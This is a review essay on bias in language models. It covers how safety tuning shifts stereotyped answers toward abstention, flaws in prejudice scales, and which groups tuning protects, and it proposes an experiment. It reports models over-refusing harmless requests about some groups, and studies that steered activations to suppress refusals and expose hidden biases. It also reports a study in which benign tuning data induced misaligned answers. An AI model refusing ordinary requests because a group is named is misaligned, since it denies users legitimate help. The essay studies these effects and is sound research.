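*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) examines what models answer when they refuse less often. Its benchmark of 4,800 questions combines 30 descriptions of people, 16 demographic categories and ten phrasings. Each question asks the model to choose one of ten groups, for example the nationality most likely to excel at healthcare fraud. To reduce refusals, the researchers adjusted the internal activity of ten open models. The share of questions with a valid answer rose from 13 to 94 per cent in Qwen 14B, and from 20 to 100 per cent in Llama 2 7B.

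All ten models then favoured some groups over others. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose Americans as strong job candidates about 91 per cent of the time, whereas equal treatment of the ten nationalities would give 10 per cent. Qwen 14B disproportionately linked Muslims with terrorism. Newer or larger models were not consistently fairer.

Himelstein and colleagues count a model as fair if it chooses every group equally often. This is a strange ideal for a question that nobody should answer by naming a group, and they suggest that other baselines may suit some contexts better. A model might also pick Americans often just because English text mentions them so much. The benchmark's neutral descriptions, such as a person who drinks water, help to check this. If the model also picks Americans for those, its preference has little to do with who makes a good employee.

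It is also unclear whether the adjustment changes the models' preferences. To check this, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B's scores on BBQ before and after the adjustment, and found only small changes. But the model still refused 69 per cent of the ambiguous questions, down from 73 per cent, so the comparison provides little evidence about the answers it would normally withhold.

Even if the hidden preferences are real, they do not show whether tuning taught a general rule. A model could follow a general rule against singling out any group for any crime in its answers, yet still associate some groups with crime more than others.

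Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared models before and after instruction tuning. The final version, from 2026, covers 30 models and over a million prompts. Many come from BBQ, in which a short passage mentions two people from different groups and a question asks which of them did something. When the passage does not say, "unknown" is the right answer. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how many of the untuned model's committed answers, stereotypical or not, became "unknown" after tuning:

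$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{\text{committed} \to \text{unknown}}}{n_{\text{committed}}}$$

The rate was over 50 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and about 40 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches abstention. In BBQ's ambiguous questions this is an improvement, but it can also make the remaining answers look better than they are. The bias score for these questions is

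$$s_{\text{amb}} = (1 - u)\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotypical}}}{n_{\text{committed}}} - 1\right)$$

where $u$ is the share of "unknown" answers. If 60 per cent of a model's committed answers are stereotypical, its score is 0.16 when it abstains 20 per cent of the time and 0.02 when it abstains 90 per cent of the time. The score falls by a factor of eight with no change in the direction of the answers it still gives.

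Abstention explains only part of the improvement, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average bias score (on a scale of −100 to 100) fell from 18.6 to 1.4 on ambiguous questions. It also fell from 31.4 to 4.8 on questions with a clear answer, where the score does not factor in abstention. By this rough measure, changes in the answers the model gave when it did not abstain account for more of the improvement than the extra abstention does, although the tuned model may simply be better at reading comprehension.

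Tuning replaced many of Llama 3.2 3B's answers with "unknown", but it removed more answers that went against stereotypes than answers that matched them. The model's bias score therefore rose from 12.0 to 15.7 on ambiguous questions and from 17.7 to 31.0 on clear ones. Stereotyped preferences also reappeared, especially in small models, on a second benchmark that offers no "unknown" option.

Jeong and colleagues also compared the internal activity of tuned and untuned models layer by layer and found it very similar, with scores above 0.94 out of 1. They infer that tuning suppresses stereotypes without removing them. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because most of a model's internal activity has nothing to do with prejudice, and tuning could change the part that does without lowering the overall score much.

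Some abstention depends more on wording than on any judgment about stereotypes. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral sentences to complete. The model refused 17.8 per cent of the English ones about a "Black person" and 8.9 per cent of those about a "Jewish person", but none in Swahili. A test that counted refusals as fair would therefore rate the model fairer in English than in Swahili.

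### Whether prejudice scales measure anything stable

Psychologists often measure prejudice by asking people how strongly they agree with a list of statements. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers rephrased the statements. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 per cent on the racism test.

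Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, as is also true of people. The correlation was 0.47, slightly too low to be significant in a two-sided test with 17 models. It could also arise because some models agree with most statements, which may give them high scores on both tests.

Jung and colleagues compared models' sexism scores with the language of the reference letters they wrote for men and women, and their racism scores with the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black and white users. The correlations were negative, so models with lower prejudice scores tended to show more bias in practice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled women's letters with words such as "warm". Some mismatch is unsurprising, because praising a woman's warmth differs from agreeing that women seek power over men. But a low score on such a test does not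 ensure that a model will treat people fairly in other tasks.

One reason may be that models have answering habits unrelated to content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts and varied the wording of each question. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. But the published counts better fit a tendency to reject the proposed statement. When GPT-4o had to choose between two labelled answers, it picked the one matching the statement 2,129 times out of 3,394. It accepted the statement less often both when asked whether it agreed (1,417 answers of "yes") and when asked whether it disagreed (1,476 answers of "no"). The other four models shifted in the same direction. A model with this habit would reject many stereotypes without having learned anything about prejudice.

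Reverse-worded items can separate such habits from a view. A test might include "Immigrants make this country worse" and "Immigrants make this country better". A model with a favourable view of immigrants should disagree with the first and agree with the second, whereas a habitual disagreer will reject both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimate the two components as

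$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r) \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

Here $\bar{R}_f$ and $\bar{R}_r$ are the average responses to the ordinary and the reverse-worded items, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\hat{\theta}$ is the trait and $\hat{b}$ is the response bias. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), a model that answers 2 to the first statement and 4 to the second has a trait score of 2 and no response bias. A model that answers 2 to both has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of −1. The two models would look equally unprejudiced if the test used only the first statement.

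Meyer and colleagues applied this method to 56 models and 29 measures of personality and attitudes to risk. On the personality measures, people who agreed more with the ordinary items agreed less with the reversed ones (correlations between −0.69 and −0.82). Among models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. Some models tended to agree and others tended to disagree. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones but still more than the average person.

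Measures with few reversed items also appeared to be the most reliable. A model that agrees with everything gives very consistent answers if every item is worded in the same direction, but contradictory answers if half are reversed.

These results may not fully apply to prejudice, because safety tuning targets prejudice more directly than it targets traits such as enjoying parties. The percentages also describe differences between models. If every model firmly rejected racism but some agreed more readily with statements in general, response bias would account for all the variation in scores, even though each model had a clear view. Researchers need to run the same analysis on prejudice scales before using the scores to compare models.

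Comparing target groups creates a further difficulty, because a model's response bias may depend on the group. In this invented example, the reverse-worded items are favourable to the group:

| Target group | Ordinary items | Reversed items | Trait | Response bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salient group | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Less salient group | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The ordinary items alone suggest that the model rejects prejudice against the salient group more firmly. With the reversed items included, its answers express the same view of both groups, but it disagrees more with any statement about the salient group. This extra disagreement may not be mere habit, since a model that rejects all generalizations about a group would disagree with both "They are unusually honest" and "They are unusually dishonest". Reversed items should therefore deny the stereotype, as in "They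 are as honest as anyone else", instead of replacing it with a flattering one.

### What an invariance test of disagreement would require

No published study appears to have tested whether disagreement is measurement invariant across target groups. Sachdeva and Boudol formally tested invariance by target, but for ratings of hate speech. The closest work on stereotypes compares languages. Dhar and colleagues warn that differential item functioning (DIF) methods are hard to apply when the "groups" are versions of a test given to the same models. Changing the language changes overall performance, so there is no obvious ability on which to match the groups. Changing the target group could likewise change how readily a model disagrees with any statement.

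Harsh Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that, in ten open models, the average preference for stereotyped sentences was lower in each of seven other languages than in English. But an item's English score correlated at only 0.23 with its score in translation, compared with 0.48 when the item was reworded in English. The pattern of preferences differed in other languages, so the lower average does not show that the models' preferences were weaker. A study of target groups should likewise compare individual claims, not only averages.

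*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) scores stereotypes by the interaction between group and attribute, that is, whether a model links an attribute to one group more than to another after allowing for the model's overall tendencies. Applied to disagreement, this method would distinguish claims a model rejects about every group from claims it rejects only about some.

A full test would give a model the same claims about every group, in ordinary and reversed wording and with the answer options in both orders. With 20 claims and 16 groups, that is 1,280 prompts. People would have to rate how prejudiced each version is and whether it is false, because some claims are true of one group but not another. False claims that mention no social group could measure how readily the model disagrees in general. A few of the claims would also have to serve as anchors.

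Refusals would need separate treatment. Disagreement can be split into two steps:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = P(\text{engage}) \times P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{engage})$$

In the first invented example, the model engages with 90 per cent of the claims about group A and disagrees with 83 per cent of those. It engages with 30 per cent of the claims about group B and disagrees with 50 per cent of those. Since the model may engage with milder claims about one group than about another, the second step should compare the groups on the same claims.

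Running the test before and after safety tuning would help separate the two hypotheses, especially with the reversed claims. A model that learned a general rule should still accept a reversed claim, such as the claim that members of a protected group are as honest as anyone else. If tuning attached a safeguard to the group's name instead, the model might reject even that claim.

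## Whether tuning data decide which groups are covered

Models are commonly thought to protect some groups better than others because safety data cover those groups more thoroughly. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* concludes that models often protect "highly represented" racial and religious groups better, and Brito and colleagues suspect that tuning has overfitted to the minorities that appear most in its data. Both infer this from the behavior of finished models. A better test is to change the tuning data and see which groups become better protected, and a few studies have done part of this.

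### What it means to be well represented

Plain frequency can't be the explanation, since Khorramrouz and Levy found groups as commonly mentioned as Americans, men and Christians among the least protected. What matters is more likely to be how a group appears in the tuning data, as this invented example shows:

| Group | Prompts paired with a refusal | Prompts paired with a helpful answer | Share refused |
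| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| B | 400 | 3,600 | 10% |
| C | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The tuning data contain as many hostile prompts about group B as about group A, so the model can learn to recognize insults to either group equally well. But of the two, only group A's name predicts a refusal, so the model is more likely to refuse harmless questions about group A. Group C's name predicts refusal as strongly as group A's, but the model has little chance to learn this from five prompts about group C.

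If tuning data determine which groups are covered, the number of hostile prompts about a group should mainly affect refusals of harmful requests, and the share of prompts about the group that are refused should mainly affect over-refusal. A count of mentions does not separate these two quantities. Group B, for example, has eight times as many mentions as group A but not more hostile prompts.

### Counts of groups in safety data

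Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, come closest to connecting such counts with behaviour. They audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, a public collection of human preferences that developers have used to train more than 200 models. Crowdworkers produced the helpful part by asking a model for advice and the harmless part by trying to provoke harmful responses. The words "old", "young" and "American" were over-represented in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part. Muslims therefore resemble group A in this collection, and Americans group B.

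The researchers then tuned three older models without extensive safety training: GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They tuned one version of each model on only the helpful part of the data, one on all the data, and one on all the data except prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. They tested the models by inserting each of those terms into the same 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 tuned on all the data refused 92 per cent of the harmless prompts about African Americans and 88 per cent of those about Hispanic people, but only 30 per cent of those with "young" and 20 per cent of those with "older". Differences in topic can't easily explain this gap, since the prompts were otherwise the same.

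Chehbouni and colleagues think that refusals broadly follow the distribution of the terms in the data, but they don't quantify the relation. Removing the prompts with identity terms lowered refusals of harmless prompts for almost every term, as we would expect if the names had become triggers. But it also changed how the models treated XSTest's prompts in general:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, all data | Harmless, identity terms removed | Harmful prompts refused, all data | Harmful, identity terms removed |
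| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

For GPT-2, removing the prompts lowered the odds of refusal by a factor of about 1.7 on harmless prompts and 1.6 on harmful ones. The model became less likely to refuse in general, perhaps because it was trained on fewer refusals. Removing the same number of random prompts instead would have shown how much the identity terms mattered.

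Many of these refusals may also be signs of confusion. When the researchers labelled about 4,200 of the preferred responses in the harmless part, only 11.8 per cent declined properly or explained the problem. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model had failed to respond sensibly. Models tuned on such data often apologized for not understanding, and the researchers' search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count those apologies as refusals.

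Other counts show that safety data cover groups unevenly, but not whether this affects how well each group is protected. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, searched three preference datasets for five terms, including "transgender" and "non binary". They found 1,043 examples in one drawn from Reddit, 250 in the Helpful and Harmless data (roughly one conversation in 600) and 12 in a third. With so few terms, the search probably missed many examples. Some of those it found were arguments about transgender athletes, which may teach a model little about refusing abuse.

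Ovalle and colleagues also found that most of the bias benchmarks developers had reported for 15 leading models covered only men and women, and few included transgender or non-binary people. Developers could therefore have neglected these groups in tuning without lowering their published scores.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HateXplain, a collection of social-media posts for training hate-speech detectors, the three most frequent target groups account for 44.4 per cent of the labelled examples and the ten least frequent for 2.7 per cent. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes 1,000 adversarial prompts for image generators, in which Black people appear disproportionately often compared with other ethnic groups. This matches the high protection of Black people in MiJaBench, but as far as is known, nobody tuned MiJaBench's models on these prompts.

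No published study appears to have compared the number of tuning prompts about each group with how well the model refuses hateful requests about that group. The claim that more prompts about a group lead to better protection is therefore an inference, and other causes could produce the same rankings.

### Other causes of the same rankings

Pretraining is one of them. Ovalle and colleagues compared four pretrained models with versions tuned on the same three preference collections. They gave each version openings such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", and a classifier counted how many of the continuations were negative. The table shows how many percentage points more often this happened for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people than for men and women:

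| Model | Pretrained only | After DPO | After supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, left it almost unchanged in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. Since the preference data were the same, the number of examples about a group can't by itself determine the result. However, these figures measure the tone of a continuation, and tuning may affect refusals differently.

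More data about a group may also fail to undo what a model learned earlier. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested which personality traits Llama 3 8B associated with text in African American English and in Standard American English. Tuning on the Helpful and Harmless data barely changed the overall pattern, even when GPT-3.5 had rewritten the data in African American English. Associations with explicitly named racial groups were easier to change. The dialect test measures prejudice about the speaker rather than about the group a text targets, so it only suggests that prejudices about targeted groups might be as persistent.

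The severity of requests is harder to separate from a group's representation in the tuning data, because both are likely to be high for the same groups. Developers have good reason to collect more hostile prompts about a group that faces persecution, and insults to that group may also do more harm. Even exact counts from every developer would not show whether models refuse those insults because the tuning data contained many of them or because the insults are more severe.

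A developer's policy can also favour particular groups, through the choice of tuning data or a separate filter. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that refusal behaviour was fairly stable within a family of models. Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, over-refusal on ToxiGen rose only from 6.6 to 8.6 per cent, and harmful responses stayed below 0.12 per cent. The paper attributes this stability to the developer's tuning objectives, but models in one family may share pretraining data, which could also explain it.

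Finally, the judge that scores the responses may detect some kinds of hatred better than others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, on hateful texts written by language models. It detected 85.1 per cent of those about religion but only 73.0 per cent of those about sexual orientation. Suppose a model gave harmful responses to 75 per cent of the prompts in each category. A judge with these detection rates and no false alarms would produce defence rates of 36 per cent for religion and 45 per cent for sexual orientation, a gap due entirely to the judge.

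### Leaving one group out of tuning

Brito and colleagues' tuning experiment avoids most of these problems by comparing one model with itself. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, they built pairs of responses to MiJaBench prompts, with a refusal by Gemini as the preferred response and Llama's own harmful answer as the rejected one. They held out the roughly 2,000 prompts about Native Americans, tuned the model on the rest with DPO, and tested it on the held-out prompts.

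The defence rate rose from 0.32 to 0.73, so the odds of a safe response increased nearly sixfold. With so many prompts, chance would account for only one or two percentage points. Safety tuning can therefore protect a group that the tuning data left out. This rules out the strictest version of the group-specific hypothesis, that each group needs its own examples.

Brito and colleagues go further and conclude that the model learned "a generalized semantic concept of harm". The training objective shows why this doesn't follow. DPO minimizes

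$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_h \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y_r$ is the refusal, $y_h$ is the harmful answer, $\pi_0$ is the model before tuning and $\pi$ is the model being tuned. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the starting model. The preferred response is a refusal in every pair, so the model can lower the loss simply by becoming readier to refuse. No pair rewards it for answering a harmless question.

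MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, so it can't detect indiscriminate refusal. A model that refused 73 per cent of all requests about Native Americans, including questions about their history, would get the published score. A model that learned to refuse every request about any social group would also refuse all harmful requests about groups held out of the tuning data, even if it had no concept of harm.

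The held-out prompts also resembled the training prompts, because Qwen wrote all of them in the same attack styles and fictional settings. The model could therefore have learned to recognize a MiJaBench prompt. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers tuned the model on three attack styles and left out the fourth, which presents hatred as an exercise in logic. The defence rate on the fourth style still rose from 0.06 to 0.39. This rise is smaller in percentage points than the one for Native Americans, but the odds increased more, about tenfold. However, the model had seen the same groups and settings in training.

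Related groups, such as Black people, Latinos and Mexicans, also stayed in the training data. Leaving out both disability categories would have been a harder test, since racist prompts have fewer close parallels to prompts about disability.

It would also help to know how much defence rates rose for the groups in the training data. Suppose they also started at 32 per cent. If they had reached 75 per cent, tuning would have helped Native Americans almost as much as everyone else. If they had reached 95 per cent, the odds of a safe response would have risen about fortyfold for those groups, and most of the benefit would have depended on having examples in the data.

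The number of pairs for each group could provide a further test. Only prompts that Gemini refused and Llama answered could form a pair, so groups that Gemini protects well probably had more pairs. If those groups also gained more from tuning, that would be some evidence that the number of examples matters.

### Partial transfer in other systems

Research on hate-speech detectors also suggests that examples about one group can help with another. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues found that, for the groups where detection was worst, detectors trained on examples about 34 groups did better than detectors trained only on examples about the group being tested. Part of the advantage may come from the amount of data, since the full training set had about 67,000 examples, or roughly 2,000 per group. The researchers' other comparisons indicate that covering more groups helps even apart from the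 added data. But the full set included examples about the poorly detected groups, so this comparison did not test detection for groups left out of training.

Transfer can look complete by one measure and partial by another, as an experiment on images shows. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that highlights the part of a picture named in a prompt. When asked to find "the criminal" among several people, the model always highlighted someone. The researchers trained it to abstain from such prompts, then tested it on sensitive words and absent objects not seen in training. In 99.8 per cent of random pairs of a prompt it should refuse and one it should answer, it gave the first a higher abstention score. But at a fixed threshold, it refused 99.8 per cent of the sensitive words from training and only 62 per cent of the new ones. It did not over-refuse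 the benchmark's prompts about visible people.

Similarly, a language model might rate a hateful request about a held-out group as worse than any harmless request, but not bad enough to refuse. Researchers who record only whether the model refused would wrongly conclude that it failed to recognize the hatred. Measuring the probability of refusal as well would show whether the model distinguishes the hateful request from harmless ones.

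### Tuning on gender and testing other attributes

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B only on BBQ questions about men and women, then tested them on age, race, religion and other attributes. They call changes on attributes outside the training data "bias spillover".

The researchers set aside 864 questions about transgender people for separate testing. Of the remaining 4,808 questions about gender, they used 3,847 for training and kept 961 for testing. They tuned the models with DPO, using two pairs of answers for each training question. Each pair had the right answer as the preferred response and one of the two wrong answers as the rejected response. Half of BBQ's passages are ambiguous and half give a clear answer, so a model can't do well in this training by always abstaining, whereas a model could do well in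 Brito and colleagues' experiment by always refusing.

The table shows the change in accuracy after tuning, in percentage points:

| Attribute | Mistral, ambiguous | Llama, ambiguous | Qwen, ambiguous | Mistral, clear | Llama, clear | Qwen, clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender (new questions) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 | +29.6 | +10.6 | +8.1 |
| Transgender identity | +4.4 | +3.9 | +0.7 | +23.4 | +19.0 | +3.2 |
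| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 | +23.6 | +9.7 | +3.3 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 | +26.7 | +9.1 | +4.9 |
| Nationality | +4.2 | +3.3 | +3.1 | +20.0 | +4.4 | +2.4 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 | +25.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 |
| Religion | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.8 | +23.5 | +17.2 | +7.3 |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.9 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +26.4 | +8.2 | +6.6 |
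| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.2 | +33.2 | +12.6 | +7.4 |

Two of the table's figures for Qwen on ambiguous passages differ from the published ones, which are +13.7 for transgender identity and −2.1 for sexual orientation. The published figures don't fit the published accuracies for clear passages and for all questions together, apparently because of a mix-up between rows, so the table uses the values that those accuracies imply.

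Tuning on gender improved accuracy on clear passages for every attribute and on ambiguous ones for most. This is wider transfer than Brito and colleagues showed, since race and nationality have less in common with gender than Native Americans have with other ethnic groups. But all the questions came from one benchmark, BBQ, and shared a format and style, so the models may have learned how to answer BBQ questions rather than anything about prejudice. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the two. Mistral also learned to follow the answer format. Before tuning, it gave invalid answers to 5 to 11 per cent of questions, depending on the attribute.

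Most of the exceptions are on ambiguous passages. Accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and Llama also did significantly worse on disability and sexual orientation. Averaging results from ambiguous and clear passages hides these losses because the gains on clear passages are larger.

Paraschou and colleagues interpret the losses as greater unfairness, but accuracy alone doesn't show this. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question names one of the two people, and a model that named the person from the stereotyped group in half of those answers would be guessing without bias against that group. On physical appearance, the same models also improved on clear passages, by 9 to 25 points. They may have become more likely to name someone, which raises accuracy when the passage gives the answer and lowers it when it doesn't. The BBQ bias score, which compares stereotyped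 with other answers, would show whether prejudice also increased.

### Transfer that goes too far

A behaviour learned in tuning can also spread to situations where it does harm. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tuned four small open models on 1,000 questions and answers in which selecting by sex is appropriate, such as choosing animals for breeding. Before and after tuning, they asked the models 1,000 questions about fairness between men and women, for example at work. An AI judge rated 0.6 to 3.4 per cent of the responses as misaligned before tuning, depending on the model, and 29.2 to 51.1 per cent after.

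Every training answer was acceptable in its own context, and the researchers had removed the few that a judge considered misaligned. The models still generalized from choosing livestock by sex to choosing people by sex. A model with a sound concept of discrimination should have treated the two cases differently.

Misalignment seems to spread to questions that resemble the training questions. Before tuning, the training and test questions produced very similar internal activity in the models. When the researchers reduced that similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. They had written the test questions to resemble the training ones, but wording was only part of the cause. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rephrasing the test questions lowered the misalignment rate, but not to its original level. The damage was also limited, since responses to XSTest's harmless prompts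 barely changed.

Safeguards might spread between target groups in the same way, without any judgment about harm. Such a safeguard would fail when an insult to a new group took an unfamiliar form, and it could make the model refuse harmless requests that took a familiar form.

The privacy experiment also tested two remedies. Mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the misalignment, but 50 examples of good answers to privacy questions brought it back to its starting level. If the same is true of target groups, a neglected group may need only a few examples of its own, and adding safety data on other topics may not replace them.

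Bakman and colleagues also found the effect in Dolly, a public collection of instructions. They selected 391 questions that ask a model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Tuning on these questions raised misalignment on others, such as which kind of job applicant to avoid, more than tuning on 391 random Dolly questions did. Counting how often each group appears in the tuning data would not reveal this cause, because a question about vehicles mentions no group.

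### Feedback from one group of annotators

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* seems at first to show much less spread. The researchers tuned seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, or White or Black people. Models tuned on women's ratings of toxicity wrote less toxic responses than those tuned on men's, but the two did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). In models tuned on ratings of emotional awareness, neither the raters' politics (p = 0.50) nor their ethnicity (p = 0.88) significantly affected toxicity.

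These comparisons are between tuned models, so they show only that changing the raters made no detectable difference on the other dimension. Tuning itself did have wider effects. In another experiment in the study, tuning on toxicity alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from tuning on emotional awareness itself. All the prompts concerned gender, and the groups were annotators rather than targets, so the study provides little evidence about whether protection spreads from one target group to another.

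### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would randomly assign the number of tuning prompts about each group. Salience, severity and pretraining would no longer be tied to the amount of tuning data, as they probably are in commercial models. Researchers could choose four religions, four nationalities, four disabilities and four sexual or gender identities, and make four copies of a model that follows instructions but has had no safety tuning. In each copy, one category would get no hostile prompts, and the other three would get 10, 50 and 250 per group. The amounts would rotate so that each category receives every amount in one of the copies. Each copy would be tuned on 1,240 hostile prompts in total, and only their targets would differ.

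Each copy leaves out a whole category, so the data include no other groups from the same category as the held-out ones. A second set of copies could instead rotate the amounts within categories, for example by leaving out one nationality and keeping the other three. If protection spread within categories but not between them, the model would have learned more than a list of names but less than a general rule.

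Harmless prompts should appear in both tuning and testing. In half of the copies, each hostile prompt would be paired with a harmless prompt about the same group, which would have a helpful answer, so that the group's name alone would not predict a refusal. The other copies would have the same number of harmless prompts, but none that mentioned a social group. If over-refusal then rose for covered groups only in the copies without pairs, the groups' names must have come to trigger refusals. The test should include both plainly innocent requests and difficult ones, such as Im and colleagues' requests to detoxify hateful comments.

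The hostile test prompts would use the same templates for every group, and people would rate how harmful each version is. The benchmark in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) is a useful model for choosing these prompts. It tests hate-speech detectors separately on unseen targets with familiar expressions, familiar targets with unseen expressions, and cases where both are new. A safeguard that applies a general rule should work in all three tests, while one that relies on resemblance to tuning examples would do worst when both are new.

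Researchers would then test for DIF before and after tuning, using harmful requests that mention no group as anchors. Let $\Delta_g$ be the change in the log-odds of refusing hostile prompts about group $g$, and $n_g$ the number of tuning prompts about that group. A simple model is

$$\Delta_g = \alpha + \lambda \ln(1 + n_g) + u_g$$

Here $\alpha$ is the change for a group with no tuning prompts, $\lambda$ measures how much additional prompts help, and $u_g$ is everything else that affects group $g$'s change. If the model learned a general rule, $\alpha$ should be large and $\lambda$ near zero, and the reverse should hold if it learned separate safeguards for each group.

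Suppose the model refuses 20 per cent of hostile prompts about each group before tuning, $\alpha$ is 1.5, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $u_g$ is zero. The refusal rate would rise to 53 per cent for a group with no tuning prompts and to 77 per cent for one with 250. On the log-odds scale, a little over half of the second group's increase would have happened without any tuning prompts about it.

The same equation should be fitted to the harmless prompts. If the model refused 2 per cent of these before tuning, an $\alpha$ of 1.5 would raise the rate to only about 8 per cent. That may look like a small side effect, but the odds of refusal would have risen by the same factor as for hostile prompts, and the model would merely have become readier to refuse. The main results would be easy to tell apart:

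| Result | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Hostile prompts: similar rise for every group. Harmless prompts: little change | A general rule |
| Hostile prompts: rise mainly for groups with many tuning prompts | Group-specific safeguards |
| Hostile and harmless prompts: the same rise in odds for every group | Blanket refusal |
| Hostile prompts: rise for held-out groups only when related groups were in the data | A safeguard that spreads by resemblance |

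Equal amounts of tuning data may still affect groups unequally. *DART* tested one tuning method on prompts about seven groups. Responses became less toxic for all of them, but the effect size was −0.17 for women and −0.70 for Muslims, on a scale where −1 would be the greatest possible reduction. Groups may differ in how toxic the responses were before tuning, or in how well pretraining prepared the model to recognize insults to them. Rotating the amounts of data across groups keeps such differences from being mistaken for effects of the data, because each group is compared with itself at different amounts.

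With two ways of rotating the amounts, two kinds of harmless prompts and three random seeds, the full experiment needs 48 tuned copies. This is feasible with a one-billion-parameter model, the size Brito and colleagues used. Repeating the experiment with a larger model from the same family would show whether $\lambda$ grows with size, as it should if larger models rely more on memorized safeguards.
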